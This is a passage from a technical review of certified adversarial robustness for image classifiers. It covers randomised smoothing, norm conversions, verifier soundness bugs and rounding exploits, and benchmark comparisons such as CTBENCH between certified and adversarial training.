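The lower bound applies only to the exact weights that were certified. Fine-tuning or compressing a network changes its weights, and the original certificates don't cover the new network. If the original had certificates for 600 of 1,000 images, the new network could easily classify only 550 correctly under attack.

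Certificates can be slow to compute, so some researchers compute them for only part of the test set. Mangal and colleagues note that evaluations of randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to images, typically use 1% of the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the certified accuracy on the full set is 50%, an estimate from 500 randomly chosen images has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Certified accuracy on the sample could therefore be 53% while accuracy under attack on the full set is 52%.

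The lower bound can fail if the evaluator counts certified images that the network misclassifies. This can happen because "robust" sometimes means that the network's output is constant and correct, and sometimes only that it is constant. Mangal and colleagues use the second meaning, calling a network robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every permitted x′. A verifier for this property can certify a misclassified image. If such images counted, a network that labels every image "cat" would have a certified accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10, although only one image in ten shows a cat.

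### Converting between norms

Many certificates limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of a change, while many attacks use the ℓ∞ ball. A change that moves each of d values by ε has Euclidean length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate therefore covers the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius ε only if its own radius is at least ε√d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4, which gives

- ℓ2 radius needed to cover ℓ∞ radius 8/255: 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74
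- ℓ∞ radius covered by ℓ2 radius 0.5: 0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255

Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 doesn't reduce the maximum ℓ2 norm of 1.74, because every value can still move by the full 8/255 in at least one direction. The smallest radius at which Lai and colleagues certify their networks, 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm, covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.65/255, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

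An ℓ∞ certificate gives only a weak guarantee against ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 covers only an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a randomised defence called HyCAS, with certificates for ℓ2 changes and tests against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, at the higher of two noise levels, the reported certified accuracy of HyCAS is 54.8% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 23.4% at 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0. Covering all ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, so the certificates, if sound, give a lower bound between 12.5% and 23.4% on accuracy under such an attack. An ℓ∞ attack of this size that reduced accuracy to 40%, well below the 54.8% certified at radius 0.5,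 would not contradict any certificate.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base network, into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels and returns the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy image. If that class has probability p, with p above one half, then g gives the same answer for every change whose Euclidean length is below

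R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.84 gives a radius of about 0.5. A radius of 1.74, enough for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, requires a probability of about 0.99975.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f. Suppose f takes a single number and answers "cat" everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11, and the input is 0. With σ = 0.5, about 0.8% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so p is about 0.992 and g has a certified radius of about 1.2. Yet f gives a wrong answer at 0.105, well within that radius. An attack on the base network can therefore reduce its accuracy far below the certified accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

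These certificates also hold only with a stated probability. For a deep network, nobody can compute p exactly, so the evaluator classifies many noisy copies and calculates a lower confidence bound, which exceeds p with probability at most α. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates from this cause is at most 10, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

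Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the lower bound on p at α = 0.001 is only about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Sample sizes of this order would explain why certified accuracy drops to zero by radius 1.0 for σ = 0.25 and by 2.0 for σ = 0.5 in the CIFAR-10 results that Dhar and colleagues list for ordinary smoothing.

A running system can't compute g exactly either. It takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies, and a close vote can differ from g's prediction. A fair attack has to target this vote and average over the noise. An attack that ignores the noise may leave accuracy high without showing that the system is robust. Dhar and colleagues point out that attacks averaging over noise have often broken uncertified randomised defences.

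### Errors in the verifier

A method that is sound in theory can still produce false proofs if its implementation has a bug. Such bugs are hard to notice because, on difficult problems, there is often nothing to check a proof against. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

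Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount this case and propose a remedy: test verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points inside the permitted boxes, by a narrow margin, and to answer correctly at the other points that attacks tried. They kept only the counterexamples that escaped both AutoAttack and PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, which left 206. Any proof of robustness on one of these 206 instances is false. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

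| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting on hidden units, 7 when splitting on inputs | two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting on hidden units, 4 when splitting on inputs | the same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | one with tanh units, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

(PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou don't support the vision transformers.)

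Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is much weaker evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect its link to a commercial solver.

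None of the verifiers produced a false proof on the 137 instances from ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, the types that most research on certified training uses. This is reassuring, but the networks are tiny, with at most 75 input values, and the verifiers failed to settle many instances.

The competition has adopted tests of this kind. In 2025 it included a version of SoundnessBench in which every instance had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any reported proof as a likely bug. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe another benchmark, made of 100 logical formulas rewritten as ReLU networks. Half the formulas have a solution and half don't, so the right answers are known in advance.

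Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one result marked as incorrect. The number ranged from one for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, to 955 for an early prototype. These counts include cases in which a tool reported a counterexample but failed to supply one, so they are not counts of false proofs. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such checkers already exist, but Zhou and colleagues note that each works only with a particular verifier.

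A certificate can also assume a mathematical property that the network only approximately has. Lai and colleagues certify networks whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs. They report that two earlier designs for such layers, SOC and LOT, can increase it, because both approximate a matrix in a limited number of steps. Small increases compound across layers. If each of 15 layers stretched distances by 1%, the whole network could stretch them by 16%, and a certified radius of 36/255 should have been 31/255.

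Dhar and colleagues build HyCAS from blocks that can at most double the distance between two inputs, and they state that a network of these blocks also at most doubles it. In general, though, these factors multiply, so two blocks that each double a distance can quadruple it, and ten can increase it 1,024-fold. If the true factor for the whole network is above 2, the radii calculated using 2 are too large.

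### Rounding

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after every operation, but most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact. Because of rounding, the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes to 0 when calculated from left to right, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 comes to 2020. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on different machines, and the verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors.

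Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false certificates from the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and took 32 certified test images from each dataset. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for permitted changes that made the running network misclassify it. They did this for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, for 320 cases in total.

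The search succeeded in 82 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The least precise of the five computations, a fast method called Winograd convolution, failed on 25 of the 32 dimmed CIFAR-10 images. On a test set of those 32 images, certified accuracy would be 100% and accuracy under attack would be 22%.

CROWN, a faster verifier based on linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. A loose verifier leaves a safety margin, which here was larger than the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard warn against relying on this margin, because they designed a network for which CROWN's certificate is false under all five computations.

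The bound can fail by much more when someone designs the network to exploit rounding in the verifier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) took an MNIST network for which the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues had reported a worst-case accuracy of 95.62% at ε = 0.1. They added a hidden switch that makes the network output a different class when one pixel is changed by a permitted amount. Rounding erased the switch in the verifier's calculation, so the verifier again reported 95.62%, although the true worst-case accuracy was 0%.

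Their countermeasure is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This permanently disables the switch in about half of the cases. In the other cases, the verifier detected the switch on 98.3% of the test images. The certificates apply to the network with the changed weights, so that is the network to deploy.

These experiments also suggest that rounding has little effect on the certified accuracy of a normally trained network. When Zombori and colleagues changed the weights of the original network by up to one part in a million, the verifier's result stayed the same for every test image. Changes of up to one part in a thousand moved the total by only 0.01 points. Ordinary rounding errors are far smaller than that, but they become dangerous when an attacker chooses the inputs or supplies the network.

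Rounding has caused disputes in the verification competition too. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits slightly, within a set tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly within the input limits. If its output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, it still earns points but doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers concede that their reference software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case may depend on the machine.

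A more precise verifier doesn't solve the problem if its proof assumes exact arithmetic, because a malicious designer can still make the network's behaviour depend on how a particular machine rounds. Jia and Rinard recommend verifiers whose bounds allow for every rounding error and whose developers state which implementations the bounds cover. Another option is a quantised network, which restricts weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps so that results can be rounded to the exact values.

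### Attacks as a test of certificates

No permitted attack can succeed on an image with a valid certificate, so researchers can use attacks to look for false certificates. Comparing only total certified accuracy with total accuracy under attack can miss many of them. In the CIFAR-10 results of Lai and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 76.1% at radius 36/255 to 62.6% at 108/255. The network therefore classifies at least 13.5% of the images, about 1,350 of the 10,000, correctly without an attack but misclassifies them under attack at the larger radius. Even if all of these images had false certificates at that radius, the certified accuracy of 40.4% would still be below the accuracy under attack.

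Checking image by image would expose these errors, but not any that the attack misses. One of the average-pooling networks in SoundnessBench has nine hidden counterexamples at ε = 0.5. α,β-CROWN certified all nine instances and the attacks succeeded on none, so certified accuracy and attack accuracy were both 100% on those instances, while the worst-case accuracy was zero. Zhou and colleagues found that this network's counterexamples lie, on average, about 0.00026 from the nearest point with a correct answer, in boxes that extend 0.5 in each direction.

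A failed attack is very weak evidence that a certificate is correct, especially since certificates are most valuable on the images where attacks fail. Planted counterexamples and independently checked proofs are better tests of a verifier because they don't depend on an attack finding the error.

### Certificates for a system in use

A deployed classifier faces new images that someone may already have altered. The theorem of Mangal and colleagues for images drawn from a distribution shows that certificates for unaltered data still give a guarantee here. If an attacker who knows everything about the network replaces each image x, whose correct label is y, with some x′ in B_ε(x), then

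P(F(x′) = y) ≥ P(F(x) = y and the verifier certifies x).

The right-hand side involves only unaltered images, so researchers can estimate it from a test set before deployment. The left-hand side is the accuracy during deployment. The system doesn't have to run the verifier on incoming images or detect which of them have been altered.

The theorem assumes that the images the classifier receives in use, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the test images. Certified accuracy measured on daytime photographs therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on nighttime ones. The theorem also assumes that the attacker changes images but doesn't choose them. If 60% of images have certificates, an attacker who can choose what to photograph may submit only images like the other 40%, and the accuracy on those could be zero. Finally, the changes must stay within ε and leave the correct label the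 same. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't have to respect such limits, but defend them as a minimum requirement.

A system can also run the verifier on each incoming image and decline to answer if the check fails. The system then certifies x′, not x. A certificate for x′ shows that the answer is constant throughout B_ε(x′). If the attacker stayed within ε, the original x is also in that box, so F(x′) = F(x) and the attack didn't change the answer. The answer is still wrong if the network misclassified x.

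A certified answer can also be wrong because the attacker moved the input by more than ε. Suppose ε = 1 and a network answers "stop" for numbers below 0 and "go" for all others. An attacker moves an input from −0.5, where "stop" is correct, to 1.5, a distance of 2. The network answers "go" everywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, so the verifier correctly certifies that the answer is constant within ε of the new input, even though the correct answer is still "stop".

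Even an attacker who stays within ε can make such a system useless. An image x with a certificate at radius ε may fail the check after a permitted change to x′, because the box around x′ can reach up to 2ε from x. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered images right. If an attacker makes all 900 fail the check and leaves the other 100 alone, every answer the system still gives may be wrong. Certificates at radius 2ε for the unaltered images would prevent this. With IBP as the verifier, any image that has one will still pass the check at radius ε after a permitted change, because IBP's bounds can only get tighter when the box shrinks.

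## Benchmark comparisons of certified and attack accuracy

Since 2018, several groups have measured how close the certified accuracy of networks trained to be certifiable comes to their accuracy under attack. They have also tested whether these networks withstand attacks better than networks trained on adversarial examples. The result depends on the radius and on how strong the adversarially trained networks in the comparison are.

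### Three early studies

Gowal and colleagues trained convolutional networks of three sizes, with 471,000 to 17 million parameters, using either IBP or adversarial training with a seven-step PGD attack. They tested all of them against PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts. Converted from error rates to accuracies, in per cent, their main results include:

| Dataset and ε | Adversarial training: standard | Adversarial training: under attack | IBP: standard | IBP: under attack | IBP: certified |
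|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.41 | 98.66 | 98.94 | 97.89 | 97.77 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.30 | 96.27 | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 84.46 | 57.99 | 70.16 | 54.91 | 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.67 | 24.05 | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 |

Adversarial training was more accurate under attack in the first three rows. It was also more accurate in the other two MNIST settings, on photographs of house numbers, and on downscaled ImageNet photographs, where it reached 29.97% compared with 9.12% for IBP. The one exception is CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where IBP led by more than ten percentage points.

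That exception depends on a weak adversarially trained baseline. The best adversarially trained network in the literature at the time had 47.04% accuracy at this radius, almost twice the 24.05% of Gowal and colleagues' own. Part of the difference comes from the attack, since the published figure is for PGD with only 20 steps and no restarts, and part comes from the network. Gowal and colleagues say that IBP's lead holds only for their set of network sizes. They also trained the adversarially trained networks with the learning-rate schedule they had chosen for IBP. On MNIST, their largest adversarially trained network did worse than the medium one, which they attribute to overfitting.

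The IBP networks in the table also have gaps of up to five points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, investigated how much of such a gap comes from attacks that fail for superficial reasons. They identified three:

- The loss is so close to zero that its gradient is useless. Their remedy is to aim the attack at the second most likely class, which makes the loss larger.
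- A perturbation switches some ReLUs on or off, so the gradient at the starting point describes a different set of active units. Here they replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some networks simply need more steps. A better starting point, in a direction where the gradient changes quickly, reduces the number.

They tried the improved attacks on four networks that other researchers had trained for certification, and compared the results with lower bounds from the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues:

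| Network | Certified accuracy | Under ordinary PGD | Under improved PGD | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40 (exact) | 54.96 | 54.09 | 34% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81 | 78.96 | 77.35 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80 | 51.76 | 51.18 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40 | 23.49 | 22.86 | 58% |

Roughly a third to a half of the gap was therefore due to missed attacks that a modest change could fix. The verifier's figure in the first row is exact, so the remaining 1.69 points must also come from missed attacks. In the other rows, the remaining gap could come from missed attacks or missed proofs.

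The ordinary attack got as many random starts as the improved one had attempts, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But both attacks were short, with only 10 gradient computations on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MNIST, so a longer ordinary attack might also have closed some of the gap. In addition, all four networks came from the same certified training method.

Lee and Chandrakasan's other experiments matter more for rankings. Among networks without robust training, one 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.14 points more accurate under an ℓ2 attack, but the difference fell to 0.41 points with the first two remedies. By contrast, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 65.58% to 64.82% under the improved PGD attack. A weak attack can therefore overstate the robustness of some networks much more than that of others, and the ranking of two networks under attack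 may depend more on the attack than on how robust the networks are.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, used a stronger attack, an extended version of AutoAttack. They compared adversarial training with four certified methods: IBP, a faster variant called FAST-IBP, CROWN-IBP (which tightens IBP's bounds at the output with linear ones), and COAP, which uses a tighter relaxation throughout. Their accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10, again converted from error rates, are:

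| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.2 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 150 |
| COAP | 57.3 | 39.1 | 22.5 | 60 |
| FAST-IBP | 52.4 | 41.5 | 32.5 | 160 |
| CROWN-IBP | 50.2 | 36.0 | 32.7 | 2,000 |
| IBP | 47.4 | 38.6 | 29.2 | 2,000 |

De Bartolomeis and colleagues' main conclusion is that certified training is less accurate than adversarial training both with and without an attack. Their table supports this at 2/255 and 4/255, and the differences are larger for ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10. The conclusion doesn't hold at 8/255, where they mention FAST-IBP as the only exception, although their numbers also put CROWN-IBP ahead of adversarial training. On MNIST, FAST-IBP beat adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks at every radius, by 94.2% to 90.5% at 0.3 and 89.6% to 67.9% at 0.4.

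The design has several weaknesses. The schedules were very unequal, as the last column shows. De Bartolomeis and colleagues took the settings for the certified methods from the original papers instead of tuning all methods in the same way, and only FAST-IBP got batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's values that helps IBP training. They used a small residual network on CIFAR-10, and their tables give one figure per method without the spread between runs. They also don't report certified accuracies, so we can't tell from this study how closely certified accuracy and accuracy under attack agree. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a deficit of 5 to 15 points at 2/255, but they could easily explain a difference of 2 points in either direction at 8/255.

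One of their experiments avoids the problem of missed attacks by restricting the attacker to randomly chosen directions, few enough to search each one from end to end. Accuracy under attack is then effectively worst-case accuracy. COAP still had a robust error up to 45 points higher than adversarial training on an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres, and up to 5 points higher on CIFAR-10, so certified training did produce less robust networks in these cases.

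### How CTBENCH works

CTBENCH, which Mao and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, is a more careful comparison. It covers two adversarial and six certified training methods:

- PGD training, the standard form of adversarial training.
- EDAC, a more recent form of adversarial training that uses an "extra-gradient" step to generalise better to new images.
- IBP and CROWN-IBP, with improved initialisation and regularisation.
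- SABR, which finds an adversarial example and applies IBP only to a small box around it.
- TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest.
- STAPS, which combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.
- MTL-IBP, a weighted average of attack loss and IBP loss, with a weight of 0.01 to 0.5 on the IBP loss, depending on the dataset and radius.

All the methods train the same network, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers, batch normalisation and more than 10 million parameters. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the last convolution is coarser to save time. Every method trains equally long on a given dataset and radius.

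Mao and colleagues tuned each method for the highest certified accuracy. They adjusted the strength of a penalty on large weights, the balance between standard and robust loss, and coefficients specific to the method, such as the size of SABR's small box. They sometimes used a training radius larger than the test radius. They also corrected mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation.

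Reimplementing and tuning the older methods considerably improved their results. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 93.10% in the literature, 93.18% with the new code and old settings, and 93.80% after tuning. The best method's lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 points in the literature to 0.15, so most of the earlier lead was due to poor tuning of IBP.

The certificates came from running IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and finally MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, on the images still without a proof, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The choice of branch-and-bound verifier hardly matters here. MN-BaB and another such verifier, OVAL, gave different verdicts on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255, though the two work on similar principles, so some agreement is expected.

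The attacks were not the same for all networks. The adversarially trained ones faced AutoAttack, and the certifiably trained ones faced PGD together with the counterexample search in MN-BaB. According to Mao and colleagues, the two are about equally strong, with the second slightly stronger on certifiably trained networks. The main results, in per cent, with certified accuracy first and accuracy under attack second, are:

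| Training method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | ≈0 / 98.97 | ≈0 / 93.83 | ≈0 / 72.41 | ≈0 / 35.93 | ≈0 / 33.16 |
| EDAC | ≈0 / 98.95 | ≈0 / 95.02 | ≈0 / 72.42 | ≈0 / 42.48 | ≈0 / 33.16 |
| IBP | 98.26 / 98.27 | 93.80 / 94.30 | 55.99 / 56.10 | 35.28 / 35.48 | 19.82 / 19.84 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21 / 98.23 | 93.90 / 94.29 | 57.11 / 57.28 | 32.59 / 32.77 | 22.14 / 22.31 |
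| SABR | 98.40 / 98.47 | 93.68 / 94.46 | 63.61 / 65.56 | 35.34 / 36.11 | 20.96 / 21.16 |
| TAPS | 98.52 / 98.58 | 93.95 / 94.66 | 61.27 / 62.62 | 35.25 / 35.69 | 21.58 / 21.71 |
| STAPS | 98.47 / 98.50 | 93.64 / 94.36 | 64.21 / 66.09 | 35.11 / 35.54 | 22.31 / 22.57 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 / 98.44 | 93.90 / 94.55 | 64.41 / 67.69 | 35.41 / 36.02 | 27.73 / 28.49 |

### A gap of 20 images, and one of more than 3,500

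For the certifiably trained networks, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are nearly equal. The IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is certified on 3,528 of the 10,000 test images and classifies 3,548 correctly under attack. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore known to within 0.2 percentage points. The largest gap for any certifiably trained network in the table is 3.28 points, for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

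For PGD training at 8/255, certified accuracy is about 0% and accuracy under attack is 35.93%, so the true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between them. However, the lower figure comes from only the first 10 test images, none of which Mao and colleagues' verifier certified within 1,000 seconds each. If we treat these images as a random sample, zero successes in ten tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true certification rate as high as 26%. The test is especially weak at 8/255 because only about 36% of the images survive the attack, so one would expect just three or four of any ten to be candidates for a proof. The verifier also ran out of time, so a longer limit might have produced some certificates. Running it on all 3,593 surviving images at 1,000 seconds each could take up to 42 days on one machine, which explains why they stopped at ten.

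A figure near zero is still plausible because of how hidden units behave in the two kinds of network. A hidden unit is unstable at an image if its input can be either positive or negative within the permitted box, so its ReLU may be on or off. Linear relaxations are exact for stable units and loose for unstable ones, and branch and bound has to split on the unstable ones. If 3% of the units were unstable in a network with 100,000 hidden units, there would be 3,000 possible splits.

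Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable units by feeding each network 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image and counting the units that switched. This gives a lower bound, since some switches may not show up in the sample. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the EDAC network had about three times as many unstable units as the IBP network. The certified methods also differ among themselves, in a way that matches their gaps. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results are:

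| Training method | Unstable units, sampled (%) | Unstable units, according to IBP (%) | Attack accuracy minus certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 0.17 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 1.88 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 3.28 |

Except for CROWN-IBP, the gap rises with the share of unstable units. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found a related pattern during training. A larger radius, classes that are closer together, and a perturbation set that points more directly at the decision boundary were each associated with more unstable units and a larger deficit of certified training under attack. They concede that nobody can change the number of unstable units alone, so this correlation does not prove causation.

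The tightness of the bounds also helps explain the gaps between certified and attack accuracy. Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of IBP's, using a linear approximation of the network around each image. A value near 1 means that IBP is almost exact. Networks trained for a large radius have much higher values than those trained for a small one, because their training relies more on the IBP term. This is why the gaps on CIFAR-10 are smaller at 8/255 than at 2/255 for most methods, even though the larger box should be harder to verify.

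At small radii, the most successful networks have the loosest bounds. Mao and colleagues certified the same six CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers of increasing strength, at 2/255:

| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
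| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Certifying with IBP ranks the six methods in exactly the reverse order of certifying with MN-BaB. MTL-IBP would look worthless with IBP, the weakest verifier, but is the best method with MN-BaB, the strongest. A ranking by certified accuracy therefore compares combinations of network and verifier. Here MN-BaB gives the same order as the attack, as expected, because it leaves so few images undecided that certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are both close to the worst-case accuracy.

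### Do certificates and attacks rank the methods in the same order?

At small radii, the six certified methods rank in the same order by certified accuracy as by accuracy under attack. This holds on MNIST at radius 0.1, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255.

At the two larger radii the orders differ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they are:

- by certified accuracy: MTL-IBP, SABR, IBP, TAPS, STAPS, CROWN-IBP;
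- under attack: SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS, STAPS, IBP, CROWN-IBP.

IBP falls from third place to fifth. On MNIST at 0.3, CROWN-IBP falls from joint second to last. But these changes in rank reflect tiny differences in accuracy. The top five certified accuracies at 8/255 range from 35.11% to 35.41%, a difference of 30 images in 10,000.

Chance in training can easily produce differences of that size. Mao and colleagues repeated the certified training with three random seeds, and the ranking by average certified accuracy at 8/255 changed: STAPS (35.32%), MTL-IBP (35.23%), IBP (34.99%), SABR (34.97%), TAPS (34.89%) and CROWN-IBP (32.49%). STAPS moved from fifth place to first. The standard deviations of the top five range from 0.18 to 0.62 points, so the certified results only support the conclusion that CROWN-IBP is less accurate than the others. Mao and colleagues don't report averages for accuracy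 under attack, but there is no reason to trust a ranking based on equally small differences there.

The rankings by certified accuracy and by accuracy under attack also stop agreeing once adversarially trained models are included. At 8/255, EDAC has 42.48% accuracy under attack, over six points more than the best certified method, but almost no certified accuracy. It also classifies 78.95% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 54.28% for MTL-IBP and 48.51% for IBP. At 2/255, both adversarial training methods reach about 72.4% accuracy under attack, nearly five points above MTL-IBP.

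Mao and colleagues observe that certified training can beat PGD training under attack when the radius is large. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods do. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR leads PGD training by 36.11% to 35.93%, but this is almost no evidence of an advantage because the gap is only 18 images, the two methods faced different attacks, and the figures come from one run of each. The certified methods were tuned for certificates, so these figures also don't show how well they could do if tuned for accuracy under attack.

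### What the certificates settle

Under the comparison rule, a network wins if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this rule settles 12 of the 15 pairs among CTBENCH's six certifiably trained networks. CROWN-IBP beats IBP, TAPS beats both, and MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR each beat all three. The order among the top three remains open. At 8/255, the rule settles only five pairs, with CROWN-IBP losing to each of the other networks.

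Comparisons with adversarial training are harder to settle because the rule can only favour the network with certificates. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS has certificates for 9,395 images and the PGD-trained network classifies 9,383 correctly under AutoAttack, so the TAPS network is more robust on this test set by at least 12 images. CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP, with 9,390 certificates each, are also more robust than the PGD-trained network, but IBP has 9,380, slightly too few for the rule to decide. The two sides were evaluated with different attacks, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the rule uses only the attack on the PGD-trained network.

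This result applies to particular networks, not to training methods in general. Over three seeds, TAPS averages 93.90% certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, which is about as large as its lead. Mao and colleagues don't report repeated runs of PGD training. With a different seed for either method, the proof might no longer hold.

TAPS's certificates are not enough to show whether its network is more robust than EDAC. The TAPS network's worst-case accuracy is between 93.95% and 94.66%, while EDAC's could be anywhere from about zero to 95.02%, its accuracy under attack. An attack that made EDAC misclassify another 108 images would prove the TAPS network more robust.

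The same arithmetic shows how far the CIFAR-10 comparisons are from being settled. At 8/255, an attack would have to break 53 more of the PGD-trained network's images, or 708 more of EDAC's, before MTL-IBP's 3,541 certificates exceeded the number left. At 2/255, it would have to break about 800 more images of either network. A slightly better attack could quite possibly break the 53. Breaking 800 more would mean that over a tenth of the images that survived AutoAttack were in fact vulnerable, which would be surprising for ordinary adversarially trained networks but isn't impossible.

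### Larger networks and more data

The three studies that compare certified with adversarial training all use fairly small networks, which matters most for the adversarial results. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack was 34.77% from certified training and 24.05% from adversarial training for Gowal and colleagues, 32.7% and 30.2% for De Bartolomeis and colleagues, and 36.11% and 42.48% for Mao and colleagues. The attacks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the certified training results span less than 4 percentage points, while the adversarial training results span more than 18, depending on who did the training and how.

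The highest published figures are much further apart. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists three adversarially trained networks with 66.1%, 70.7% and 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius. All three are WRN-70-16 networks, which are ten times as deep as CNN7.

In 2024, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues reached 41.78% certified accuracy in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, 1.39 points above the previous record for deterministic certificates. Their network, SortNet, doesn't use IBP. Like the networks of Lai and colleagues, it has a built-in limit on how far its scores can change. In SortNet, no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value, so the answer is certified when the top score leads by more than 2ε.

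SortNet's standard accuracy is 54.75%, which is lower than the best adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack. This doesn't prove that the adversarially trained network has the higher worst-case accuracy, because it has no certificates. SortNet's certificates guarantee correct predictions on 41.78% of images, but the network misclassifies about 45% of images even without an attack.

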